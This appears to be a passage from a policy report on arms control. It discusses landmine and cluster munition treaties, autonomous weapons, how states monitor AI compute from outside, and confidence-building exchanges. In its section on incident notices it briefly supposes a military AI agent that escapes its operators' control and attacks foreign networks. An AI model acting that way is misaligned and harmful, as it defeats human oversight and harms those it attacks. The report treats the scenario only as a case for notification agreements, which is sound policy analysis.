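| Outsiders' stocks | About 160 million in 1999; under 50 million by the early 2020s | No reliable total; the United States alone reported about 728 million bomblets in 2004 |

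The fall in outsiders' mine stocks is probably the least reliable number here, though it looks the most impressive. Much of it comes from China stating that it held under five million mines, when the Monitor had assumed 110 million. Some of those mines may never have existed. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have together destroyed only about a quarter as many bomblets as the United States reported holding in 2004.

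### How much the treaties caused

Use and production of mines have fallen, but some of the decline began too early for the treaty to have caused it. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and last produced them in 1997. The campaign that led to the treaty may have helped bring about those changes.

Another explanation is that the outsiders were following a different rule. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines without banning them. Armies also had their own reasons to cut back, since unexploded bomblets endanger the advancing troops of the side that dropped them, and guided weapons can do some of the same work.

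Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner make the general version of this objection in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), arguing that states that seem to follow a custom are often just doing what suits them. Downs and colleagues raise the same problem about shallow treaties.

To tell whether the Mine Ban Treaty restrains states outside it, one would want to see an outsider refrain from using mines when it had a use for them. Most of the evidence about great powers doesn't meet that test. China has not fought a major war since the treaty was signed in 1997, so it has given up little by not using mines. Russia kept using them, in Chechnya among other places, and India and Pakistan mined their border heavily during the crisis of 2001–02. Bower's argument that the treaty influences the strongest outsiders therefore depends mainly on the United States, the subject of Bower's later article "Entrapping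 Gulliver" (2020).

The American record offers some evidence that treaties affect states that never join them. The last known American use of anti-personnel mines was in Afghanistan in 2002, when special forces laid them while waiting for a helicopter, as TRT World reports from Pentagon records. The last known American cluster munition strike was in Yemen in 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). American forces then fought for years in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria without either weapon.

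American policy documents from those years are harder to explain by military convenience alone. In 2008, soon after other states had adopted the cluster munition treaty, the Pentagon decided that by 2019 it would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. In 2014 the Obama administration promised not to make or buy more anti-personnel mines, and not to use them outside Korea. In 2022 the Biden administration returned to a similar policy and said it would "align" American use outside Korea with key provisions of the mine ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). An army that merely had no need for mines could have left them in storage without measuring itself against a treaty its government had refused to join. The treaties probably affected what American officials felt able to defend in public, and through that,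 what they authorised.

### What happened when armies wanted the weapons again

That influence did not last once the weapons looked useful. The first Trump administration put off the 1% standard indefinitely in 2017. In 2020 it cancelled the Obama policy on mines, saying the restrictions could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". Biden restored most of the mine policy, but sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

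On 2 December 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum (Department of War, 2025) that removed all geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders authorise them. He also ordered a new policy, with recommendations due within 90 days. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the policy was (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). The organisation had seen evidence that American forces scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The system they used can also deliver anti-personnel mines, though nobody has shown that they used it to do so.

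Hegseth's memorandum kept one restriction. American forces may use only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, and each active mine must be built to self-destruct within 30 days. This rule is stricter than the 1996 protocol. The United States designed it for itself, and the commitment to give up long-lasting mines dates from 2004, when the Bush administration adopted it while rejecting the treaty.

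The treaty's influence through suppliers and allies has weakened too. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped, but has since signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). The Israeli government owns the new supplier, so there are no private shareholders who might object. Some of the American cluster munitions for Ukraine travelled through Germany, which is a party to the treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more from Türkiye, partly through companies in Bulgaria, which is also a party.

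The stigma against cluster munitions persists, but governments apply it selectively. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for using them, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". The United States was buying cluster munitions at the time. Cooper evidently expected the accusation to hurt Iran, which suggests that the stigma still matters, though it did not stop the American purchases.

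The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions never much affected Russia, which has used both weapons widely in Ukraine. Ukraine, which belongs to the mine ban but not to the cluster munition treaty, has also used both. Cluster munitions are known to have killed or injured 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the five governments that newly used anti-personnel mines were those of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

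### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). By October 2026, Finland was planning to acquire a million mines, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026).

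Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the country is then at war, when the war ends. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The campaigners' monitoring group, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, considers this unlawful because the treaty has no provision for suspension and prohibits mines "under any circumstances" (*Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025). UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently by drone.

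In these cases the outsider influenced the members, because Russia's war drove them to set aside the ban on anti-personnel mines. The five withdrawals also weaken the pressure that allies can put on the United States, since six NATO members, instead of one, are now free to use these mines, and American troops would help defend five of them.

The treaty still has 162 parties, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently. Lithuania is still the only country to have left the cluster munition treaty, but this is little evidence of resolve in Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, which never joined it.

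### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Stigma depends on someone being able to show who used which weapon. When mines appeared near Iranian villages in March 2026, three weapons experts identified the model from photographs. CBS News reported that the United States was the only party to the war known to have the system that scatters them. The model alone was nearly enough to identify the user and the possible offence.

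The wreck of a drone would reveal little about whether a human or software chose the target. The same aircraft can attack in either mode, depending on its software and perhaps on a setting changed shortly before the attack. The victim's injuries would be the same in both cases. Investigators would need the drone's mission records, which the army that holds them has strong reasons to withhold. A government accused of breaking a norm against autonomous targeting can say that a human chose the target, and outsiders will usually be unable to prove otherwise.

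Mines also kill for decades after a war, and civilians made up about 84% of recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. Campaigners could therefore keep pointing to new victims whose deaths and injuries no military purpose could excuse. Autonomous weapons that crash or run out of power usually can't act on their own any more, although their warheads can still explode. Their military value is also rising, partly because a drone that needs no pilot keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. American restraint on mines weakened when the military value of mines rose, so similar restraint on autonomous weapons would be harder to achieve.

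Pressure through suppliers may also be weaker. A company can drop a minor line of bomblets, but image recognition and navigation software have large civilian markets, and investors are unlikely to abandon every firm that sells them. Investors might still refuse to fund a company that advertises drones for hunting people.

Allies have a better chance of influencing a state that stays outside a treaty. NATO forces share targeting data and fight through common networks. If most European countries accepted a ban on certain autonomous weapons, their officers would have to ask how American drones use the data their forces provide. The United States might then find it easier to keep one set of procedures that its allies can accept. But countries near Russia would have to join first, and the withdrawals from the mine-ban treaty suggest that several of them would hesitate.

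A customary ban on autonomous weapons is a distant prospect. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on these weapons by wide margins, but they mostly call for talks and do not declare any particular weapon unlawful. A vote against them is therefore not yet a clear objection to a specific prohibition. If a rule began to form, the United States and Russia would probably object at once, while China has so far left its position vaguer.

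### How to tell whether a norm is working

An observer would first need to know what the outsider was doing before the norm appeared. In 2012 the Pentagon adopted its own directive on autonomous weapons, which required senior officials to review some of them and called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If American forces simply went on following such a policy, a later treaty could take no credit for it. Better evidence would include the following:

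- The outsider cancels or redesigns a weapon that works and that it could afford, and internal documents or officials' testimony connect the decision to the norm.
- It builds human approval into the hardware, or into software that commanders in the field cannot change, so that foreign buyers and allies can check it.
- When others accuse it of an autonomous attack, it releases mission records or punishes those responsible, instead of only denying the charge.
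- Its forces are more careful in joint operations with treaty members than when they fight alone, which would point to the influence of allies.

The most convincing sign that a treaty influences a state outside it would be restraint when the state's drones are jammed, because autonomy is most useful then. People on the battlefield could see if the drones regularly broke off attacks after losing contact with their operators, even though the state had the software to continue. This behavior would still need careful interpretation, because a drone that continues may be following a target a human had already chosen, and one that turns back may just have poor software.

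## Monitoring a state that has not agreed to be monitored

An army does not need a rival's permission to watch whether the rival's drones turn back when jammed. States have long monitored one another with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. In 1961, the Soviet Union had accepted no limits on its long-range missiles and no inspections of them. That September, after the first successful American spy satellites had photographed the country, US intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers for these missiles. Some earlier forecasts had run to several hundred.

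### Monitoring without a rule

Verification means checking a state's conduct against a rule it has accepted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of rules on large-scale AI computing into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared uses comply, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. An outsider declares nothing, so every data centre in the country counts as undeclared. Other states can estimate what it is doing, but because it has accepted no rule, they have to decide for themselves whether that is too much.

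A state outside the regime is also free to hide its activities. In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment. No government has made a similar promise about data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify AI rules: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They single out national intelligence as something a state may be able to do alone, but say its effectiveness is unclear. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

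Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect verification to need some participation from the monitored country. They advise governments to track chips through the supply chain rather than hope to detect secret data centres. Tracking chips is harder with China than with most countries because Huawei develops its own AI chips.

Unilateral monitoring does have one advantage for the watched state, which need not worry that visiting inspectors will leak its secrets.

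### What each source of information shows

Satellite images are the easiest evidence to obtain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst with images at 50-centimetre resolution can identify a large data centre's main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. Images taken over several months also show how fast construction is going. In the report's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. But satellite images do not show how many chips are inside the buildings or what type they are.

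Cooling equipment gives a rough measure of power use, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. TechSpot reports that such estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. Electricity records would be more exact, but the watched country's utilities hold them.

Sales and production figures help show who owns AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and it does not reveal how the chip is used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how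 China uses its computing power without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers.

Trade records can also expose some of the smuggling that breaches American export controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or fewer than 500 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.) Shipping records are good for identifying particular routes and companies, but they are a poor basis for estimating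 the total amount smuggled.

Publications and job advertisements show what a country's researchers are working on until the researchers stop publishing, and even then their silence can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This kind of inference works only in a field that used to be open, and it reveals little about how far a project has got.

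People inside a project know much more than outsiders. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave *The Sunday Times* photographs and details of the site's weapons work. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he then spent 18 years in prison.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. In a state outside the regime, such a programme would have no legal protection, so other states would have to rely on defectors and spies. An article in the CIA's journal, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), predicts that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical intelligence cheap while flooding analysts with noise and disinformation. The argument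 is reasonable, though the CIA has an interest in its conclusion.

Recovered weapons are useful mainly for judging what they can do. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, carried an Nvidia computer module and could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can trace such parts to their suppliers, but they get this evidence only after the weapon has entered combat.

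### Measuring Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, is the most detailed recent attempt to measure a Chinese AI site from outside. It estimates the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from commercial satellite images and public documents.

Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the North zone has far fewer cooling towers. They excluded that zone because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling. This left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment.

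The type, size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. The estimated total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts (MW).

Cottier and Bye next looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recordings of different colours. Three buildings were running by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start by December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry on the site, estimates current power use at 170 MW. This estimate assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development area.

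Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month lag between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

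Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold range. Even the upper bound is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's estimated capacity, so the uncertainty hardly affects that comparison. But if a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, no one could tell from this estimate whether Horinger was above or below the cap.

The result fits what is known about production. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites. But this is a weak check, because the same sales estimates went into the calculation.

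The type of chip is probably the most important assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, so 170 MW could run about 170,000 of them, twice Horinger's estimated capacity. There is no sign that Huawei has filled the halls with smuggled Nvidia chips, but the cooling towers would look much the same if it had.

Several inputs, including the performance of the chips and a notice about the completion of the fourth building, also came from Huawei or local government. A government that wanted to keep a site secret would not publish them. The method also measures only capacity. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI has acknowledged that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. The servers at Horinger suit both training new models and running existing ones, but a cap on training would not cover the second use.

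Outside observers get plenty of warning. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects one more AI building to open in February 2028, which would raise the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* similarly tracks another Chinese site and puts it at 123,000.

### The chance of finding a hidden site

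Huawei has been open about its Horinger site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how well outsiders could find unannounced sites, and conclude that this depends mostly on size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers, which look out of place next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket.

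The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open-source project, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

These results are for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten say, others cannot rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Horinger, at 81,000, is within the range. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could still be found for many of the 4.5 million untraced chips. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

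Monitoring would be much more likely to succeed with the state's cooperation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips under a deal between them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The estimate relies partly on customer records from chip companies, and a state outside the deal would have no obligation to hand over its own.

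Published work on how soon a search would succeed also assumes cooperation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers covert networks of computing sites in the United States and sets a goal of finding at least one site in a network within about two years, with 95% probability. The deadline reflects how fast covert computing power loses its value. The paper combines three annual rates of 6%, 50% and 3%:

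ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03 ≈ 0.49 a year

At that rate, the value falls to about 37% of its starting level after 740 days.

A 95% chance of detection over two years equals a constant chance of about 78% a year, so more than a fifth of such networks would go undetected through the first year. The plan also involves random physical inspections, which other states could not carry out on an outsider's territory. The search would presumably take longer with an outsider, and that delay would make its rivals less willing to hold back themselves.

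### False alarms

Anyone who checks many sites will also flag innocent ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 computing sites, 100 of which host a restricted project. A test catches 90% of the restricted sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A 90% catch rate is ambitious. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international nuclear safeguards aim for roughly that rate when a state diverts a significant amount of material, and those safeguards include inspections.

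The test flags 90 restricted sites and 495 innocent ones, so a flagged site has only about a 15% chance of being restricted. In general, the chance is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of sites that are restricted, t is the share of restricted sites that the test flags, and f is the share of innocent sites that it flags.

Further tests of the same quality help a lot, provided that their errors are independent:

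| Tests that a site must fail | Restricted sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Three | about 73 | about 1 | 98% |

The cost of this extra certainty is that more restricted sites escape: 10 with one test, 19 with two and about 27 with three.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Satellite images and power estimates both pick up large buildings that give off a lot of heat, so an ordinary data centre could fail both tests for the same reason. If a fifth of the 495 innocent sites are certain to fail the second test as well, about 119 innocent sites fail both tests instead of 25, and the chance that a site flagged twice is restricted drops from 77% to about 41%. A report from someone who works at the site would add more information than another satellite image.

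The result also depends heavily on how rare restricted sites are. If only one site in 1,000 is restricted, a site flagged by a single test has less than a 2% chance of being restricted. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A regime that monitored small sites as well as large ones would have to rule out many more innocent sites, using less accurate tests.

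A 15% chance is a good reason to order more images or question a defector. It's a poor basis for a public accusation.

### How visible each activity is

The four activities that AI arms control might cover differ widely in how much other states can see.

| Activity | What outsiders can often see | What they usually cannot see | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the most capable models | Large data centres, some chip purchases | Which model the chips are training, if any | High for capacity, low for use |
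| Autonomous weapons | Field tests, exports, wreckage | Whether software chose the target | Medium |
| AI that advises commanders | Contracts, speeches, trade-fair demonstrations | How far officers rely on its advice | Low |
| AI in nuclear command | Radar sites, published doctrine | Software and launch procedures | Very low |

These ratings are rough judgements, and the one for training applies only to large sites. Outsiders would struggle to detect small sites, training runs spread across many sites, further training of an existing model, or research into more efficient algorithms. Large sites may also matter less in future, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

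The hardware of autonomous weapons is fairly visible, but the software is not, and even treaty members would have trouble checking one another's. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

Software that advises commanders can run on ordinary military computers. Governments and contractors often boast about such systems, so their existence is rarely a secret. Other states would most like to know whether an officer studies each recommendation or approves it in seconds, but they cannot see this by satellite.

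Nuclear command systems are among the most closely guarded a state has. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation after a nuclear attack. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it. An AI tool inside a modern command system would be even harder to notice.

### Who pays, and who sees the results

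Watching a known site is cheap. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing a campus of 10 square kilometres once a month would cost between $1,800 and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. Searching for unknown sites costs far more. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single pass over the whole country would cost some $144 million even at the lowest price, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough. Spies and intercepted communications would add to these costs.

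A state outside the regime pays nothing towards its own surveillance, whereas in a cooperative arrangement the monitored states would pay part of the cost. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China deal, estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that even harmless non-members are a burden because members have to monitor them. The burden is heaviest early on, when few members share it, and for small countries with little intelligence capacity. The group therefore proposes that major economies, including the United States and China, join early and do much of the initial work.

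That doesn't help if the United States and China are the outsiders. In a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, many members would be NATO allies that depend heavily on American intelligence. The United States can restrict access to commercial images too. An American company, Vantor, supplied pictures of Horinger, and in March 2025 Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. Members would probably have to rely on European suppliers such as Airbus, or build a shared system. France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the United Nations in 1978, but both superpowers opposed it.

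Sharing intelligence is difficult even within one government. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI set up a joint organisation to collect intelligence on Chinese AI, with shared leadership and computer systems. Analysts across the agencies would see all the raw intelligence so they could warn senior officials of imminent risks. The think tank also wants the agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally.

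Governments find it hard to share evidence with each other, because a detailed report may expose the spy or the intercepted line it came from. If a government withholds those details, others have to take its word. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented satellite images and recorded conversations to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Several members were unconvinced, and after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles. Open evidence avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI has published its Horinger calculations in a spreadsheet, so a sceptical government can buy its own images and redo the sums.

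### What a finding is worth

Suppose that the members do find a large undeclared site and agree on what it is. Whether that prospect would have deterred the outsider depends on what happens next. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives a simple condition for a state that is bound by a rule. If p is the chance of getting caught, breaking the rule pays only when

p × penalty < (1 − p) × gain

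If p is 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. But an outsider has broken no rule, and if the members have not agreed on a response, the penalty may be close to zero. In that case, raising p from 50% to 95% makes almost no difference to the outsider's decision.

Work on detection tends to leave open how to respond to a finding. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis at detection. The MIRI group proposes responses that escalate from sanctions to seizing or disabling hardware, but intends them for projects that are credibly moving towards superintelligence. Members of a more modest regime would need to agree in advance what kind of finding calls for a response, how sure they must be, and who decides. If they wait until after a discovery, the outsider can exploit their disagreements, and the members that trade most with the outsider will have a motive to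 doubt the evidence.

Monitoring can help the members even when it does nothing to deter the outsider. A year or two of warning gives them time to adjust their plans. Monitoring can also reassure them, as the Horinger estimate should reassure a government that fears China is about to overtake the United States in computing power. But that government may not act on the reassurance. By the end of 1961, American leaders knew that the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

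## Exchanging information without accepting limits

Satellite photographs let Washington count Soviet missiles, but they gave neither government a way to ask what the other was doing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line without limiting either side's weapons.

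The line is an early example of reciprocal transparency, in which rivals exchange information without limiting either side's forces or technology. A power that refuses limits can therefore still take part. Diplomats call most such exchanges confidence-building measures, which are meant to keep governments from misreading one another.

### From crisis lines to declared training runs

A crisis line is the least intrusive form, since each side reveals only what it chooses to say.

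Incident notices require more of a government, because it has to report its own accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version might cover a military software agent that has escaped its operators' control and is attacking foreign networks. The notice would help the other side tell an accident from an attack, but it would also reveal that the sender's safeguards had failed. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous military vehicles, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They also suggest marking such vehicles so that crews who encounter them know they are autonomous.

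Rivals can also share testing methods without sharing results. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to compare ways of estimating an explosion's size. With AI, however, even a description of a test can be sensitive. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon partly lists the steps for making one.

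A government that publishes its weapons-review procedures tells rivals who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests it has to pass, but not how a particular weapon fared. Parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon would be lawful, but they don't have to publish how they do it. The United States is not a party, yet it publishes its directive on autonomous weapons.

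Notice of exercises reveals actual military activity. The Vienna Document of 2011, a European confidence-building agreement, calls for 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. A similar notice could warn that a large drone swarm will be flying autonomously in a certain area, so that other states do not mistake it for an attack. But these arrangements offer little protection against a state that is planning an attack. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia about its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month.

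The most intrusive exchange would cover the training of AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation. A joint technical body would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could still train models of any size, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. The agreement would be binding, though, so a power that refuses all legal obligations would presumably refuse this one.

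### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals in an arms race could save money and keep the same military balance by cutting their forces equally. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do this because the information that proves a state is keeping its promise can also help an enemy attack or coerce it.

A simplified version of their argument has one variable, t, which measures how visible a state's weapons are to its rival. It runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the rival catches cheating in time.

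1. A state that cheats gains G if it gets away with it and loses L if the rival catches it. Cheating does not pay when tL is at least (1 − t)G, so t must be at least G / (G + L).
2. Visibility also makes the state easier to attack, which costs it Vt. It saves S by not racing. It will accept the deal only if Vt is no more than S, so t can be at most S / V.
3. A deal is possible only if the minimum visibility is no higher than the maximum.

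Suppose G is 30 and L is 20, so visibility, t, must be at least 0.6. If S is 10 and V is 12.5, the state can tolerate visibility of up to 0.8, so a deal is possible between 0.6 and 0.8. If V is 25, the state can tolerate only 0.4, so no level of visibility works, and both sides keep arming although both would prefer a deal they could trust.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great-power arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. The fear of exposure can be well founded. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

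Satellites make a deal easier because inspections add only the exposure beyond what satellites already reveal. If satellites already make a state visible to a level of 0.3, the state in the example with no deal could tolerate visibility of up to 0.7, which is enough for a deal. This is consistent with the history of missile limits. Washington and Moscow agreed on the first ones in 1972, when both had satellites that could count silos.

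In an exchange without limits, neither side has to prove compliance, so there is no minimum amount of information it must disclose. Each side will accept the exchange if it thinks the reassurance it gains outweighs the vulnerability it exposes. Rivals that could never agree on missile limits can therefore agree on a hotline. But they lose the assurance that the minimum disclosure would provide, and the recipient often can't tell whether the information is true.

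The two sides may also value the same exchange differently. Chinese officials have long argued that nuclear transparency favours the stronger power, because a small arsenal survives partly by staying hidden. A country that trails in computing power could likewise argue that declaring training runs favours the leading country, though it might also gain more from knowing what its rival is doing.

Vaynman and Volpe's article "Dual Use Deception" (2023) explains how the two features that put AI in their "dead zone" make the trade-off worse for any technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, a rival needs more information to detect cheating, which raises the minimum a state must disclose. If the technology is widely used, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers the maximum the state can safely disclose.

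Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. But a fermenter, as Daley notes in summarising others' work, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant that houses it is full of commercial secrets. Daley places large AI training clusters between the two, since outsiders can find the sites but can't easily tell who the chips are being used for.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

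Improved monitoring could let states verify more while intruding less, but Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that it can also make verification more intrusive. Software that detects a forbidden training run in a stream of records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly it could mobilise them for war. A rival can also store the records and analyse them again a few years later with better models.

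A government that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more nervous. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to every remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard, which means more intrusion.

The earlier example shows when this would happen. With V at 12.5, the minimum visibility of 0.6 gives the watched state an exposure of 7.5, less than the 10 it saves. Suppose a new tool detects cheating twice as well from the same data, but triples the damage a rival can do with that data. The state now needs to hand over only half as much, but its exposure rises to 11.25, which is more than it saves, and the deal collapses. If the tool only doubled the damage, the exposure would stay at 7.5. Better monitoring therefore shrinks the room for agreement only if it improves spying more than it improves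 detection. Daley gives good reasons to expect AI to do this, but no measurements.

He uses the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests as a historical example. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that August did not ban underground tests.

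In Daley's account, each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismological expertise. A hypothetical example shows how little the science could have settled. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous events a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven about a 55% chance. Whether either chance is enough depends on how much damage five secret tests would do and how badly a government wants the treaty.

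The dispute supports Daley's point about politics better than his point about monitoring. Washington had earlier asked for about 20 inspections a year, but lowered the figure partly because new seismic research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions. Better monitoring brought the two sides closer, though not close enough to agree.

Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. He accepts that a country that expected its next model to give it a lasting and decisive lead would have no reason to warn its rival.

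### Proving compliance without revealing the rest

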